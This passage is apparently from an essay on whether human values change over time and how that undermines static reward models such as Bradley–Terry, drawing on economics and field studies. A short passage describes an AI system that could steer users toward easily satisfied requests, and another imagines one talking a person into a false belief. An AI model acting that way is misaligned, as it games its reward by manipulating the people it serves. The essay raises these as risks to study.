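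For a language model, engineers replace the clips with pairs of written answers, but the mathematics has changed very little. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this kind of reward model the canonical implementation, and *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still calls the 2017 set-up the standard framework. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the language model on the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that these methods also assume that a reward or utility function describes people's preferences well.

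The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Only the difference $d = r(A) - r(B)$ matters. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player will beat the other. To fit the model, engineers choose the scores that make the observed answers most probable. With one pair of options, and $k$ out of $n$ people choosing $A$, the best fit sets the predicted probability equal to $k/n$, which gives

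$$d = \ln \frac{k}{n-k}.$$

Suppose that 800 out of 1,000 people in one generation prefer $A$. The difference is $\ln(800/200) = \ln 4$, or about +1.39. In the next generation only 200 out of 1,000 prefer $A$, and the difference is about −1.39. If an engineer pools the two sets of answers, $A$ has 1,000 votes out of 2,000, and the fitted difference is 0. A difference of 0 means that people are indifferent between $A$ and $B$, which was true of neither generation. It also gives an AI system no reason to favour either answer, so an accidental feature, such as length, may decide between them.

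When the samples are unequal, their sizes decide the result. If three quarters of the comparisons come from the older generation, 65% of the pooled votes go to $A$ and the difference is about +0.62. Suppose a company starts with 1,000 comparisons from the older generation, adds 100 a year from the younger one, and keeps them all. Its model will favour $A$ until the tenth year, even though four out of five of the people it now asks prefer $B$. The company could discard old comparisons or give them less weight, but it would have to decide how quickly, because the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't specify a rate.

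Christiano and colleagues warn that the reward function "may be non-stationary", meaning that their estimate of it keeps changing as comparisons come in, which makes training harder. They fit each new estimate to all the comparisons collected so far, regardless of when each was made.

The number +1.39 is also easy to misread within a single generation. According to the textbook, the model treats each item as having a hidden strength and people's choices as a noisy reflection of it. The 80% figure could mean that a typical person would choose $A$ four times out of five, or that 800 people always prefer $A$ and 200 always prefer $B$. The score measures how far people agree, and it can be a poor guide to how much they care. For example, if everyone preferred tea to coffee only slightly, the best-fitting difference would be infinite.

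*Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that when a model is fitted to pooled judgements from people who differ in ways the data doesn't record, its scores rank the options by Borda count. This voting rule gives an option one point for every other option a voter places below it. The date of a judgement can be one of those unrecorded differences. For example, 55 older people might rank staying at home first for a mother of small children, part-time work second and full-time work last, while 45 younger people rank part-time work first, full-time work second and staying at home last. Staying at home would beat either alternative in a direct vote, 55 to 45. But part-time work gets 145 Borda points and staying at home gets 110, so a model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would favour part-time work.

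That may well be a sensible compromise, since nobody in either group puts part-time work last. But the result depends on which options the engineers included. If they had not asked about full-time work, staying at home would have won.

*To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) avoids pooling by using the same formula to fit a separate reward function for each user. This drops the assumption that everyone shares the same values, but each function still has no time variable. If a user changed her mind halfway through giving feedback, her function would average her earlier and later preferences.

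How engineers collect comparisons also affects whether the target is determinate. Christiano and colleagues let people say that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them. They counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and left incomparable pairs out of the data. Leaving those pairs out is harmless when the task is a backflip. But the same method would have left out the comparison made by the daughter who can't rank nursing her father against a post abroad, and the fitted function would still have assigned a number to each of her options. Engineers construct the function to be complete, so its completeness is no evidence that her preferences are complete.

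None of this makes the method useless or unusually crude. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that treating preferences as static is reasonable when a system deals with people over short periods and on narrow tasks. They also argue that the people who rate answers for AI companies are mostly judging whether an answer meets a standard, such as being helpful or harmless, rather than reporting their own preferences. If so, their judgements needn't become outdated when their personal tastes change. But standards change too. In 1936, a conscientious rater could have judged an answer harmful, and marked it down, for encouraging a wife to take a job.

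### How common the assumption is

A method's formulas show what it leaves out, but not whether its users have noticed. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues tried to find out by auditing the literature in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, released in August 2026. They started from four highly cited papers, including the one by Christiano and colleagues. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept 94 that dealt seriously with value alignment. Two annotators then answered a list of questions about each paper.

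They found that 53% of the papers treated values as static, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. They also found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 91% did not identify whose values they were discussing.

The 53% figure is much less reliable than it looks. The annotators agreed on whether a paper treated values as static or dynamic only 51.0% of the time, the lowest rate for any question Smart and colleagues report. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.133, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Smart and colleagues write that agreement averaged around 85% overall, but the fifteen rates they list average about 70%. The wording of the question may explain some of the disagreement, because a paper counted as static if it held that values do not change, but also if it left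 their change unexplained. An engineer who says nothing about the next generation might firmly believe that values last, or might just be thinking about a product with a life of eighteen months.

The other two headline figures are more reliable, since the annotators agreed about 85% of the time on each. But they partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose the sample. At least three of the four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, so papers that cite them will tend to use preferences too. Smart and colleagues say the figure for utility maximisation is unsurprising, because utility maximisation is built into reward modelling.

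The sample also ends in 2024. Since then several writers, including Tomašev and colleagues, have said outright that human values are not fixed, and an audit of 2026 papers might well find a smaller share that treat values as static. The formulas have changed less than the opinions, since both of the 2026 papers that use the Bradley–Terry model fit a function with no time variable.

### Constant tastes in changing circumstances

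A defender of the stable function can accept everything so far and reply that people's circumstances have changed but what they want has not. The best version of this argument comes from economics. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that tastes "neither change capriciously nor differ importantly between people". They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when two people or two generations behave differently, economists should look for a difference in prices, incomes, skills or information instead of giving up and saying that tastes differ.

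To make this work, they separate what people buy from what they ultimately want. A household has a utility function

$$U(Z_1, \dots, Z_m),$$

and the $Z$s are things like enjoyment of music, health or social distinction, which nobody can buy ready-made. The household produces them from goods, time and skill. $U$ never changes, but the cost of producing each $Z$ does.

Stigler and Becker give the example of people who hear a lot of good music and come to want more of it, which they attribute to an acquired skill, though most of us would call it an acquired taste. Suppose a beginner needs an hour of listening to get one unit of enjoyment, and an experienced listener needs twenty minutes. The same enjoyment takes the experienced listener a third of the time, so she seeks more of it, just as people generally buy more of something when its price falls. But she may not spend more hours listening,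 which talk of taste would not suggest. Her hours depend on how much more enjoyment she seeks now that it takes less time.

They also use the idea to explain why the young adapt faster than the old when an economy changes permanently. Older people have spent decades acquiring knowledge and habits that suit the old conditions, and they have few years left to benefit from replacing them. The young would lose less and benefit for longer, so they change more even if both groups want exactly the same things. This explanation seems testable, because if it is right, a 60-year-old who expects to work until 75 should adapt more than one who is about to retire.

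Like Marx, Stigler and Becker describe something constant beneath a great deal of historical variety. In their account, Marx's two eaters, one with a knife and fork and the other with hands and teeth, could have the same $U$ but different skills and equipment. They disagree with Marx over what to call this difference. Marx thought that production creates new wants, while Stigler and Becker would say that it changes the resources needed to satisfy old ones.

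For value learning, their argument suggests giving the reward function a second input, $r(x, c)$, where $x$ is the answer or outcome and $c$ describes the circumstances. In the example of the two generations, let $c = 1$ when jobs are scarce, as they were for the first, and $c = 0$ when jobs are plentiful, as they were for the second. Then a single function fits both:

$$r(A, c) - r(B, c) = 2.78c - 1.39.$$

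The function gives +1.39 for the first generation and −1.39 for the second, with no change in anyone's values. It also predicts that people will split evenly when jobs are moderately scarce, at $c = 0.5$, and that about 80% of the younger generation will choose $A$ if a slump brings back $c = 1$. If they don't, the function is wrong. When researchers can measure $c$ without looking at the choices it is supposed to explain, Stigler and Becker's argument is testable, and often a good one.

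The trouble comes when $c$ can be anything. Let $r_t(x)$ be whatever people happen to want at time $t$, however wildly it changes from one year to the next. Now define

$$R(x, t) = r_t(x).$$

$R$ is a single function that never changes, because it already includes every change. If the date, or a label such as "younger generation", can count as a circumstance, no change of heart would ever count as a change in values. The same is true if a person's whole state of mind counts among the facts. Such an $R$ also doesn't help an engineer with next year, because it has no entry for next year until that year's choices are known.

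Most real cases fall between these two. Stigler and Becker tie musical skill to past listening and education, both of which a researcher could measure. But two people with the same schooling and record collection may still differ, and a researcher might then suppose that one of them has some further skill that nobody has measured. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (2014), an experiment that borrowed Stigler and Becker's title, used a randomised intervention to change people's opportunities and measured their competitiveness, confidence and attitudes to risk. It found considerable differences between individuals at any one time. These differences count against the idea that tastes are alike, unless one attributes them to unmeasured circumstances.

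Stigler and Becker wrote that their thesis can't be proved directly and that economists should judge it by how useful it is. They called the hypothesis "trivial", in the sense that it merely asks economists to apply their ordinary reasoning as widely as they can. This may be excellent advice for economists, since it discourages lazy explanations, but a rule about how to do research can't assure an engineer that a function fitted today will still be right in twenty years.

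Their argument also supports existing reward models less than it first seems to. Stigler and Becker treat the utility of the $Z$s as constant, but they expect the demand for particular goods to shift as circumstances change. Reward models score particular answers, which are more like goods than like $Z$s, and the basic Bradley–Terry model has no input for circumstances beyond what the question or answers mention. So if Stigler and Becker are right, these scores should go out of date whenever circumstances change enough, and their defence of constant tastes supports using a different model.

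Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising raises a further difficulty. They argue that advertising leaves tastes unchanged but alters what people believe, "correctly or incorrectly", they get from a product, and so lowers the price of what they ultimately want. In their model, a misleading advertisement can therefore look much like a product improvement. Likewise, an AI system that talked a person into a false belief would leave that person's tastes unchanged.

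Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a related problem with reward functions that take context as an input. If a system maximises the sum of $r(x_t, c_t)$ over a long period and can influence $c_t$, it has an incentive to create circumstances that make high scores easy to achieve. For example, it might steer a user towards requests that are simple to satisfy. Keeping the function constant does not protect the user from this.

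### What choices alone cannot reveal

Stigler and Becker's argument is harder to assess because we can't determine a person's tastes from their choices alone. Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and one that gives every outcome the same reward fits all behaviour. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the function under which the person's actions score furthest above the alternatives.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed that the problem is worse once people can be irrational. They describe a person by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is what the person wants and $p$, the planner, is how they turn wants into actions. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $p(R)$. For any behaviour and any $R$, some planner would produce that behaviour from that $R$. The man who orders beef every day may like beef and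 be good at getting what he likes. He may want nothing in particular and order beef from habit. Or he may hate beef and always choose what he hates. Watching him for longer won't help, since all three descriptions predict the same orders.

The proof of that result takes two lines. The last two descriptions of the man are obviously silly, but Armstrong and Mindermann's more surprising finding is that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule them out. The silly explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be, and the sensible one is probably more complicated, because it has to include all the particular ways people go wrong. This part of their argument is only semi-formal, since how simple something is depends on the language used to describe it. They conclude that a system needs some assumptions about what counts as reasonable behaviour, and that it cannot get these from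 behaviour alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that assuming people make reasonable use of limited time and attention may be enough to avoid the problem.

The result also bears on whether values change, although Armstrong and Mindermann do not discuss this. Take the man who switched from beef to lentils. If $p$ stayed the same and $R$ changed, he used to want beef and now doesn't. If $R$ stayed the same and $p$ changed, he always wanted above all to be healthy and took ten years to act on it. His lunches fit both explanations equally well. The polls on married women's work could also mean either that Americans came to want something new or that they slowly got better at pursuing what they had always wanted.

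People choose between such stories by relying on their sense of what a reasonable person would do. Armstrong and Mindermann take some comfort in how often people agree about when somebody else is being irrational. But people who agree about this usually live in the same society at the same time. Many Americans in 1936 might have thought a wife was mistaken about her own interests if she took a job she didn't need, while many of their grandchildren would think she was mistaken if she turned it down.

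## Evidence from societies: do social conditions form what people value?

If people judge what is reasonable by standards they share with their neighbours, it matters where those standards come from. Marx's answer involves three claims, each stronger than the last. The first is that values differ between societies. The second is that they differ because people live under different social conditions, such as laws, schools or levels of wealth. The third is that the conditions that matter most are relations of production and property, meaning who owns the land and workshops, and who works for whom.

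These claims need different kinds of evidence. Researchers can show that values differ by asking the same question in two places. To show that social conditions cause the difference, they need a case where conditions changed for reasons unrelated to people's values. Otherwise the values may have produced the conditions, as when a country has a generous welfare state because its citizens always wanted one. To support Marx in particular, the change should affect property or work and leave schools, newspapers and police much as they were.

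### How much values differ

In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares; otherwise, neither gets anything. A player who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. University students in rich countries usually offer 40% to 50%, and for a while economists could assume that people in general would do the same.

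*In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich et al., 2001) reports results from the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The average offer ranged from 26% among the Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon to 58% among the people of Lamalera, an Indonesian whaling village. Machiguenga families work mostly on their own, whereas a whaling boat needs a crew, and the crew needs rules for dividing the whale. Across the fifteen societies, people offered more where they traded more in markets and where their living depended more on cooperation with people outside the family. A player's age, sex or wealth did very little to predict their offer.

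This is about what Marx would have expected, since the offers vary with how a society produces what it lives on. But fifteen societies is a small sample, they differ in much besides their economies, and the researchers ranked them on cooperation partly by their own judgement. Some of the differences may also come from how people understood the game. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, players often turned down offers of more than half. A large gift there puts the receiver in the giver's debt, so they may have been refusing an obligation that a student in Los Angeles would not have faced.

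Since 1981, the World Values Survey has put similar questions to samples of people in dozens of countries. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who led it for many years, used its results to argue that security changes what people care about. As *Constructive Alignment* summarises the argument, people's core values reflect the conditions they knew early in life, and a society's values change as new generations replace old ones. In Inglehart's best-known test, people chose between national goals. Those who had grown up with war and hunger tended to pick order and stable prices, while those who had grown up in prosperity more often picked free speech and a say in government, and kept doing so as they aged.

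Stigler and Becker's argument suggests a weakness in the test: when prices are rising fast, anyone might name inflation as the urgent problem, whatever they care about most. Clarke and Dutt objected in 1991 that Inglehart's measure moved with inflation and unemployment for this reason. Their objection accounts well for short swings in the answers, but less well for a gap between generations that lasts through good years and bad.

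Inglehart and Baker (2000), in *Modernization, Cultural Change, and the Persistence of Traditional Values*, found that economic development was associated with large shifts in values across 65 societies, but that a Protestant, Orthodox or Confucian past still affected values in countries with similar economies. If relations of production alone determined values, a religion that most people no longer practised should not have made so much difference.

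Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, used the same survey to compare 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that values had moved apart. The gap widened most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest, though neighbouring countries within regions grew more alike. The overall divergence is a more direct problem for Marx. If social relations form values, values should grow more alike as one mode of production spreads, and capitalism spread through Eastern Europe and much of Asia in this period.

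A Marxist could reply that a country of factory workers and a country of shareholders have different places in the same world economy, or that forty years is too short. Jackson and Medvedev also found that countries with similar incomes per head held similar values throughout, which fits the view that social conditions matter. But income per head measures how much a society produces, not the relations of production that Marx's claim is about. The surveys clearly show that values differ, but they can't show why, because nobody assigned countries their incomes or religions at random.

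### East and West Germans after reunification

Germany came closer to an experiment. The Allies divided it after the Second World War for reasons unrelated to Germans' views on welfare. In 1988 an East German with a university degree took home on average only 15% more than a manual worker, compared with 70% more in the West. In October 1990 the East joined the Federal Republic and adopted its economic and political system.

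Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006), in *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, compared the two populations afterwards, using an annual panel survey of the same German households. In 1997 and 2002, respondents said whether the state, private providers or some mixture should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick, the old, families and people who need care. The economists counted "only the state" and "mostly the state" as support for the state.

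Forty-five years of communism left East Germans more supportive of state provision than West Germans. In 1997 they were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely to want the state to provide, depending on the question, after accounting for differences in age, income, education, occupation and family. East Germans were also poorer on average and lived in regions that received large transfers, so some of them may have been answering out of self-interest. When Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln took regional transfers into account, the gap shrank by about a quarter.

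The gap was also larger among people who had lived longer under communism. It was between 3 and 11 points among Germans born after 1975, who were children or young teenagers when the Berlin Wall fell, and between 21 and 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. Age alone could not explain this pattern, because older people in the West tended to want less from the state than younger people did.

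The main criticism is that East and West Germany already differed before the division. Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, point out that the border followed the boundaries of older states and provinces. They found differences across the later border in county data from the 1920s. In 1925, manual workers made up 35.6% of the labour force in the counties that became West Germany, and the share was 11.8 percentage points higher in those that became East Germany. In the election of December 1924, left-wing parties won 25.4% of the vote in the future West and 40.6% in the future East.

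Between 1945 and the building of the Wall in 1961, about a fifth of the East German population left for the West. They were better educated than the West Germans they joined, and they wanted less from the state. Their departure would have widened the gap between East and West even if communism had changed nobody's mind. It also weakens the evidence from age, because older East Germans belonged to the generations that had chosen whether to stay.

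These objections do not apply to some other evidence. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that the gap shrank between 1997 and 2002. They attributed about two thirds of the change to individuals changing their views, and the rest to older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood. Pre-war voting and flight to the West cannot easily explain why the same person gave a different answer five years later. Becker and colleagues accept that communism had some lasting effect on political preferences, and they support this with a comparison within the East. People near the inner German border suffered forced relocations and constant controls. Their districts had voted more heavily for the communists before Hitler than other parts of the East had, but after 1990 they gave the communists' successor party fewer votes.

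If the counties with more factory workers were already voting for the left in 1924, as the critics' figures suggest, then work and politics were linked before any communist government existed there. This is a correlation, but Marx would have predicted it.

Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated from the change between 1997 and 2002 that East and West Germans would agree 20 to 40 years after reunification. This now looks too optimistic. In the panel's 2017 survey, which repeated the same questions, East Germans were still about ten points more likely to want the state to look after the sick. That gap had narrowed by only 1.5 points in fifteen years, and at that pace it would take about another century to close. The gap between East and West narrowed clearly only on support for the unemployed, mainly because younger people had replaced older ones. Part of the narrowing since 1997 also came from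 West Germans, who had come to favour a larger role for the state.

Parents seem to pass the difference on to their children. Among Germans born in the 1990s, those with a parent from the East were more likely to want the state to support families and older people, while being born in an eastern state made no measurable difference by itself. Property relations in the East changed within a few years, but people kept the values they had formed under the old system and passed them on to children who had never lived under it. If values follow social relations, they do so after a long delay.

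Becker and colleagues describe experiments with students in Magdeburg, in eastern Germany, and Essen, in the west, in 1995 and 2009. The eastern students were less willing to share with strangers in both years, and the difference did not shrink. So communism did not simply make people more communal, and a person can want the state to look after the sick but still keep the money in an anonymous game.

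The German evidence gives good support to the claim that social conditions form some values. But it can't isolate the effect of property ownership, because East Germany had a state-run press, a ruling party and schools that taught Marxism-Leninism as well as state-owned factories. East Germans may have come to rely on the state because it employed them or because their teachers told them to.

### How work and property could shape values

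Marx left a gap in explaining how social relations shape what people want. The economist Samuel Bowles did most to fill it, in his review *Endogenous Preferences* (1998). Bowles argued that markets and other economic institutions not only allocate goods but also affect which kinds of people and which habits do well. One way they do this is through people's jobs. Surveys by the sociologist Melvin Kohn found that parents whose work required independent judgement wanted their children to think for themselves, while parents who worked under close supervision put more weight on obedience. A clerk who gets by at work by following instructions may well conclude that the same habit is needed elsewhere in life.

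Social conditions also shape values through the way societies raise children. Bowles cites a 1959 comparison by Barry, Child and Bacon, who found that herding and farming societies tended to train children to be obedient and responsible, while hunting and fishing societies emphasized self-reliance more. This makes economic sense, because a careless child can lose a family's herd and a hunter who waits for instructions may go hungry.

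Like Stigler and Becker, Bowles distinguishes a change in preferences from a new response to new circumstances. The same person can haggle in a bazaar and share at a family dinner without any change in preferences. This distinction is hard to apply to the parents Kohn studied, who may have chosen jobs that suited attitudes they already had. To test whether jobs or property change preferences, someone would have to assign them at random.

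### Land titles in Buenos Aires

In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied wasteland in San Francisco Solano, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. The land consisted of thirteen tracts with different private owners, though the families thought it belonged to the state. In 1984 the provincial congress passed a law to expropriate the tracts and give the squatters titles. Eight owners accepted the compensation. Five went to court, and most of those cases were still unresolved twenty years later. Whether a family received legal title therefore depended on the decision of an owner it had never dealt with, and some families got titles while neighbours who had arrived at the same time did not.

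In *Property Rights and Beliefs*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004) used this accident to test whether property changes what people think. Their 2003 survey focused on 313 households that had settled before the owners decided whether to sue. They also asked the same questions of a sample of people across greater Buenos Aires.

| Answer | Squatters without title | Squatters with title | Greater Buenos Aires |
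|---|---|---|---|
| One can succeed without a large group | 32% | 44% | 44% |
| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| People who make an effort end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| One can trust other people | 30% | 41% | 48% |

The answers about effort hardly differed, and of the other three differences, the one on trust is the least certain. Still, land titles seem to have brought very poor families most of the way to the outlook of other people in the city. The published version, *The Formation of Beliefs*, also reports a large effect, with an overall index of pro-market beliefs 20% higher among squatters with titles.

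Oddly, the families with titles were the least convinced that success takes a group. The occupation had succeeded only because hundreds of families acted together, and those with titles had gained most from it, so if people simply learned from experience, they should have been the most convinced. Di Tella and colleagues suspect that people adopt beliefs that are useful to them, since a family that still needs the courts to decide in its favour has more reason to believe in solidarity than one that is saving for a new roof. The data also fit a Marxist explanation they mention, in which owning property makes the poor more receptive to a story about getting ahead that schools and newspapers tell on behalf of the rich.

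The 2004 draft also contains a finding that matters more for alignment. Owning property changed the squatters' beliefs about how the world works, but not their values. To measure values, Di Tella and colleagues asked how the world ought to work. For example, they described two bricklayers, one faster and more punctual, the other with more children to support, and asked whether it was fair to pay the faster one more. They also asked whether a family may occupy land that its owner is not using. Squatters with and without titles gave much the same answers to these questions.

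Stigler and Becker could cite this result in their favour. Di Tella and colleagues suggest that values belong in the function a person maximises and beliefs among the constraints, and only the constraints seem to have changed. But the result is weaker than it looks. With about 300 households, the margin of error on the belief questions was around twelve points either way. If the questions about values were no more precise, the survey would usually have missed a real shift of ten points. Beliefs and values are also hard to separate. Someone who says that money is indispensable to happiness may be describing the world, but she may also be saying what she wants.

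### Land titles in Benin

An even closer test of Marx's claim took place in Benin, in West Africa. In many villages there, people farmed land under customary rights, which depended on their place in the community and were enforced by local authorities. In 2010 and 2011 the government surveyed and registered plots in some villages, which gave farmers something close to private property that a state court would protect. It chose 294 villages for the reform by public lottery from the 576 that qualified, and the other 282 kept their customary rights.

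For *Strangers' property* (2024), Fabbri, Dari-Mattiacci and Rizzolli visited 32 of the villages about ten years later. They had villagers play a game in which one player could take, without punishment, any number of the ten tokens held by an anonymous stranger from another village. The ten tokens were worth about 85 US cents in total. In villages with registered land, players took about 12% less. The effect came mainly from people whose own plots were registered and who had easier access to the courts. In *The Virtuous Cycle of Property*, two of the three economists had found a similar effect between members of the same village.

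So a change in property relations altered how people treated other people's belongings, even without police watching. It did not make them better people in general, since it hardly affected their honesty or generosity in games that Fabbri and colleagues also had them play. Villagers may have learned something fairly specific about what belongs to someone else.

Other experiments on the same reform had mixed results. *How Property Shapes Distributional Preferences* (2021) reports that villagers affected by the reform were more willing to accept inequality that came from luck, but no more willing to accept inequality that came from merit. This may help explain the null result in Buenos Aires, where squatters were asked about merit, in the question about bricklayers, but not about luck. If so, property can change judgements of fairness as well as beliefs.

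The results on trust conflict. *Property Rights and Prosocial Behavior* (Fabbri, 2020) found that the effect depended on the area. In a poorer district with fewer links to markets, the reform did not increase trust, and people became less cooperative and less trustworthy. Later experiments found no evidence that the reform led villagers to trust a wider range of people. If the same legal change makes people more cooperative in one district and less cooperative in another, knowing who owns the land is not enough to predict what the owners will value.

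A Marxist could fairly object that neither reform went very far. The squatters of Solano faced the same labour market with or without titles, and a farmer in Benin who gets a certificate probably still grows the same crops with the same tools. Marx was writing about whole societies that changed their way of producing over generations, which researchers cannot randomise. The randomised evidence therefore comes from small changes in property. The one large change, in Germany, came with a new press and new schools, so it is hard to separate their effects from those of the economic change.

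Even so, property seems to form some of what people think and do. The evidence doesn't support Marx's belief that it matters more than anything else. Countries with similar economies still differ in their values according to their historical religions, and German parents passed on attitudes after the economy that produced those attitudes had gone. The broader claim that social conditions shape values is much better supported. It is also enough for most purposes in AI alignment, because an outdated reward model is the same problem for an engineer whether people's values changed through property ownership or schooling.

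### How fast values move

The studies also show roughly how fast values change, which matters more to such an engineer than why they change. The rates below divide the changes in the figures above, and in the American polls on married women's work, by the time they took. These rates are averages, and some people will have changed much faster than others.

| What changed | Size and period | Points per year |
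|---|---|---|
| American approval of married women's work | 37 points, 1936–1969 | 1.1 |
| The same | 33 points, 1969–2025 | 0.6 |
| Gap between East and West Germans on the state's role | 2 to 7 points, 1997–2002 | 0.5 to 1.4 |
| The same | 7 points or less, 2002–2017 | Under 0.5 |
| Three beliefs of squatters who received titles | 11 to 18 points, within 5 to 14 years | At least about 1 |

The squatters may have changed faster than the table suggests. Some received their titles around 1990 and others in 1997 or 1998, yet Di Tella and colleagues detected no difference between the two groups in 2003, so most of the change could have happened within the first five years of ownership.

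A shift in opinion of about one percentage point a year generally seems to be fast. Suppose 60% of people prefer one answer to another today, and that share falls by one point a year. After ten years, the majority will change sides. If an engineer replaces all the training data every year, the model will never be more than about a point behind public opinion. If the engineer instead pools every year's judgements, the model will keep recommending the old answer until the twentieth year, a decade after the majority changed.

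Different values also change at different rates. Becker and colleagues report that after reunification, East Germans' trust in institutions converged with that of West Germans, but their lower trust in other people showed no sign of converging. Updating a reward model on a single schedule would therefore be too slow for some questions and more frequent than necessary for others.

### What stays the same

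The best evidence that values have something in common everywhere comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. For *Universals in the Content and Structure of Values* (1992), he asked people in twenty countries to rate dozens of values as guiding principles in their lives. Based on these ratings, the values fell into ten groups: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. "Universalism" means concern for all people and for nature, and "benevolence" means concern for the people one is close to.

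Schwartz found that the groups form a circle. Values next to each other, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together, and values on opposite sides, such as power and universalism, tend to conflict. For example, a person who cares a lot about getting ahead of others usually cares less about equality. The pattern holds in very different countries, but it held less well in some African samples and in poor rural areas. This seems to have been a problem with the abstract questionnaire rather than a difference in values, because the pattern held better when Schwartz and colleagues instead gave respondents short descriptions of people and asked how much each person was like them.

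Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies Across Cultures*, also found considerable agreement about which values matter most. Benevolence usually ranked at or near the top, and power at or near the bottom. People rated their own values, and few like to admit that they value power. Many of the samples also consisted of teachers and students. Even allowing for these limitations, the agreement extends well beyond basic needs such as food and shelter, and it counts against the strong claim that nothing in human nature is constant.

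It tells a designer less than one might hope. Suppose that people in two societies both value security and self-direction, and that a young man can stay on the family farm or move to the city. The farm scores 8 for security and 3 for self-direction, and the city scores 3 and 8. If a society gives security a weight of 0.6 and self-direction 0.4, the totals are

$$\text{farm} = 0.6 \times 8 + 0.4 \times 3 = 6.0, \qquad \text{city} = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.4 \times 8 = 5.0.$$

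If the other society swaps the weights, the totals swap too, and the city scores higher, 6.0 to 5.0. The two societies agree on what is valuable, how those values conflict, and the facts about farms and cities, but they still give opposite advice. Inglehart's work suggests that the weights are what a more secure childhood would change.

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) looked for constancy in moral rules instead. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, they searched ethnographers' accounts of sixty societies for seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession. The ethnographers had recorded whether people considered the behaviour good or bad in nearly a thousand cases, and people considered it good in all but one. The exception was in Chuuk, Micronesia,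 where people reportedly admired open theft because it showed that the thief feared nobody.

This agreement is impressive, but the ethnographers did not record all seven rules in every society, and a missing rule could have been either absent or unrecorded. The larger limitation is that the study examined whether people approve of each behaviour, not how they rank them. Someone can approve of both helping a cousin and dividing a resource fairly, but an official with one job to give away has to choose between them. Curry and colleagues expected societies to rank the seven differently.

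The rules also leave their terms undefined. Everyone may agree that people should respect prior possession, but the families in Solano and the owners who fought the expropriation in court could both appeal to that rule. The owners had the deeds, while the families had built houses on wasteland and by 2003 had lived there for more than twenty years. An AI system given only the universal rule could not have determined whose land it was. It would have had to get the rest of the answer from Argentine law, the neighbours or the people who trained it.

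## Evidence from individuals: unstable judgements and influence by AI systems

The results of an opinion poll can stay the same while individual people change their minds. If 100,000 people switch from one answer to the other in a week, and another 100,000 switch the opposite way, a pollster will find no change. But an engineer who has fitted a separate reward function to each person will have 200,000 functions that are out of date. Surveys of whole societies, conducted years apart, miss these changes. They also can't isolate how a conversation with an AI system affects the person who has it, so researchers have to test individuals to study either.

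### Who should get the kidney

Keswani and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people to choose which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, past violent crimes and the chance that the body would reject the organ. Participants judged 60 pairs per session, over up to five sessions. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and facts reordered so that people would not recognise the pairs.

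On average, people departed from their own most common answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient. Each person saw a pair six to ten times. Even someone who tossed a coin every time would depart from their most common answer only about 34% to 38% of the time, so an average of 20% is high.

This doesn't yet show that anyone's values changed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person whose scores for two patients differ by a constant 1.39 will choose the higher-scoring patient 80% of the time and the other patient 20% of the time, even though the scores never change. Keswani and colleagues found that people's answers varied more on pairs they found difficult, and they argue that the variation is therefore more than random noise. But random slips around a constant preference would produce the same pattern,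 because a small slip is enough to reverse a close decision.

Comparing answers over time is a better test. If people only make slips, answers they give a week apart should agree as often as answers they give on the same day. Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for 10,000 random pairs. The predictions matched less often when more time had passed between the sessions, so some people probably did change how they decided. The effect was small, though, with a correlation of −0.12 between elapsed time and agreement.

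Keswani and colleagues also split the participants at the median, first by how steady their answers were and then by how steady their fitted models were. Of 404 people, 147 were in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. These numbers don't measure how common instability is, because a median split puts half the people in the less steady group however steady everyone is. When the researchers trained neural networks on each person's own choices, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. The gap was only 5 points with a version of GPT-2, an early language model, trained on everybody's choices together, but this model made more errors for every group. For the least steady people, errors also increased with the number of questions since training in three of four tests.

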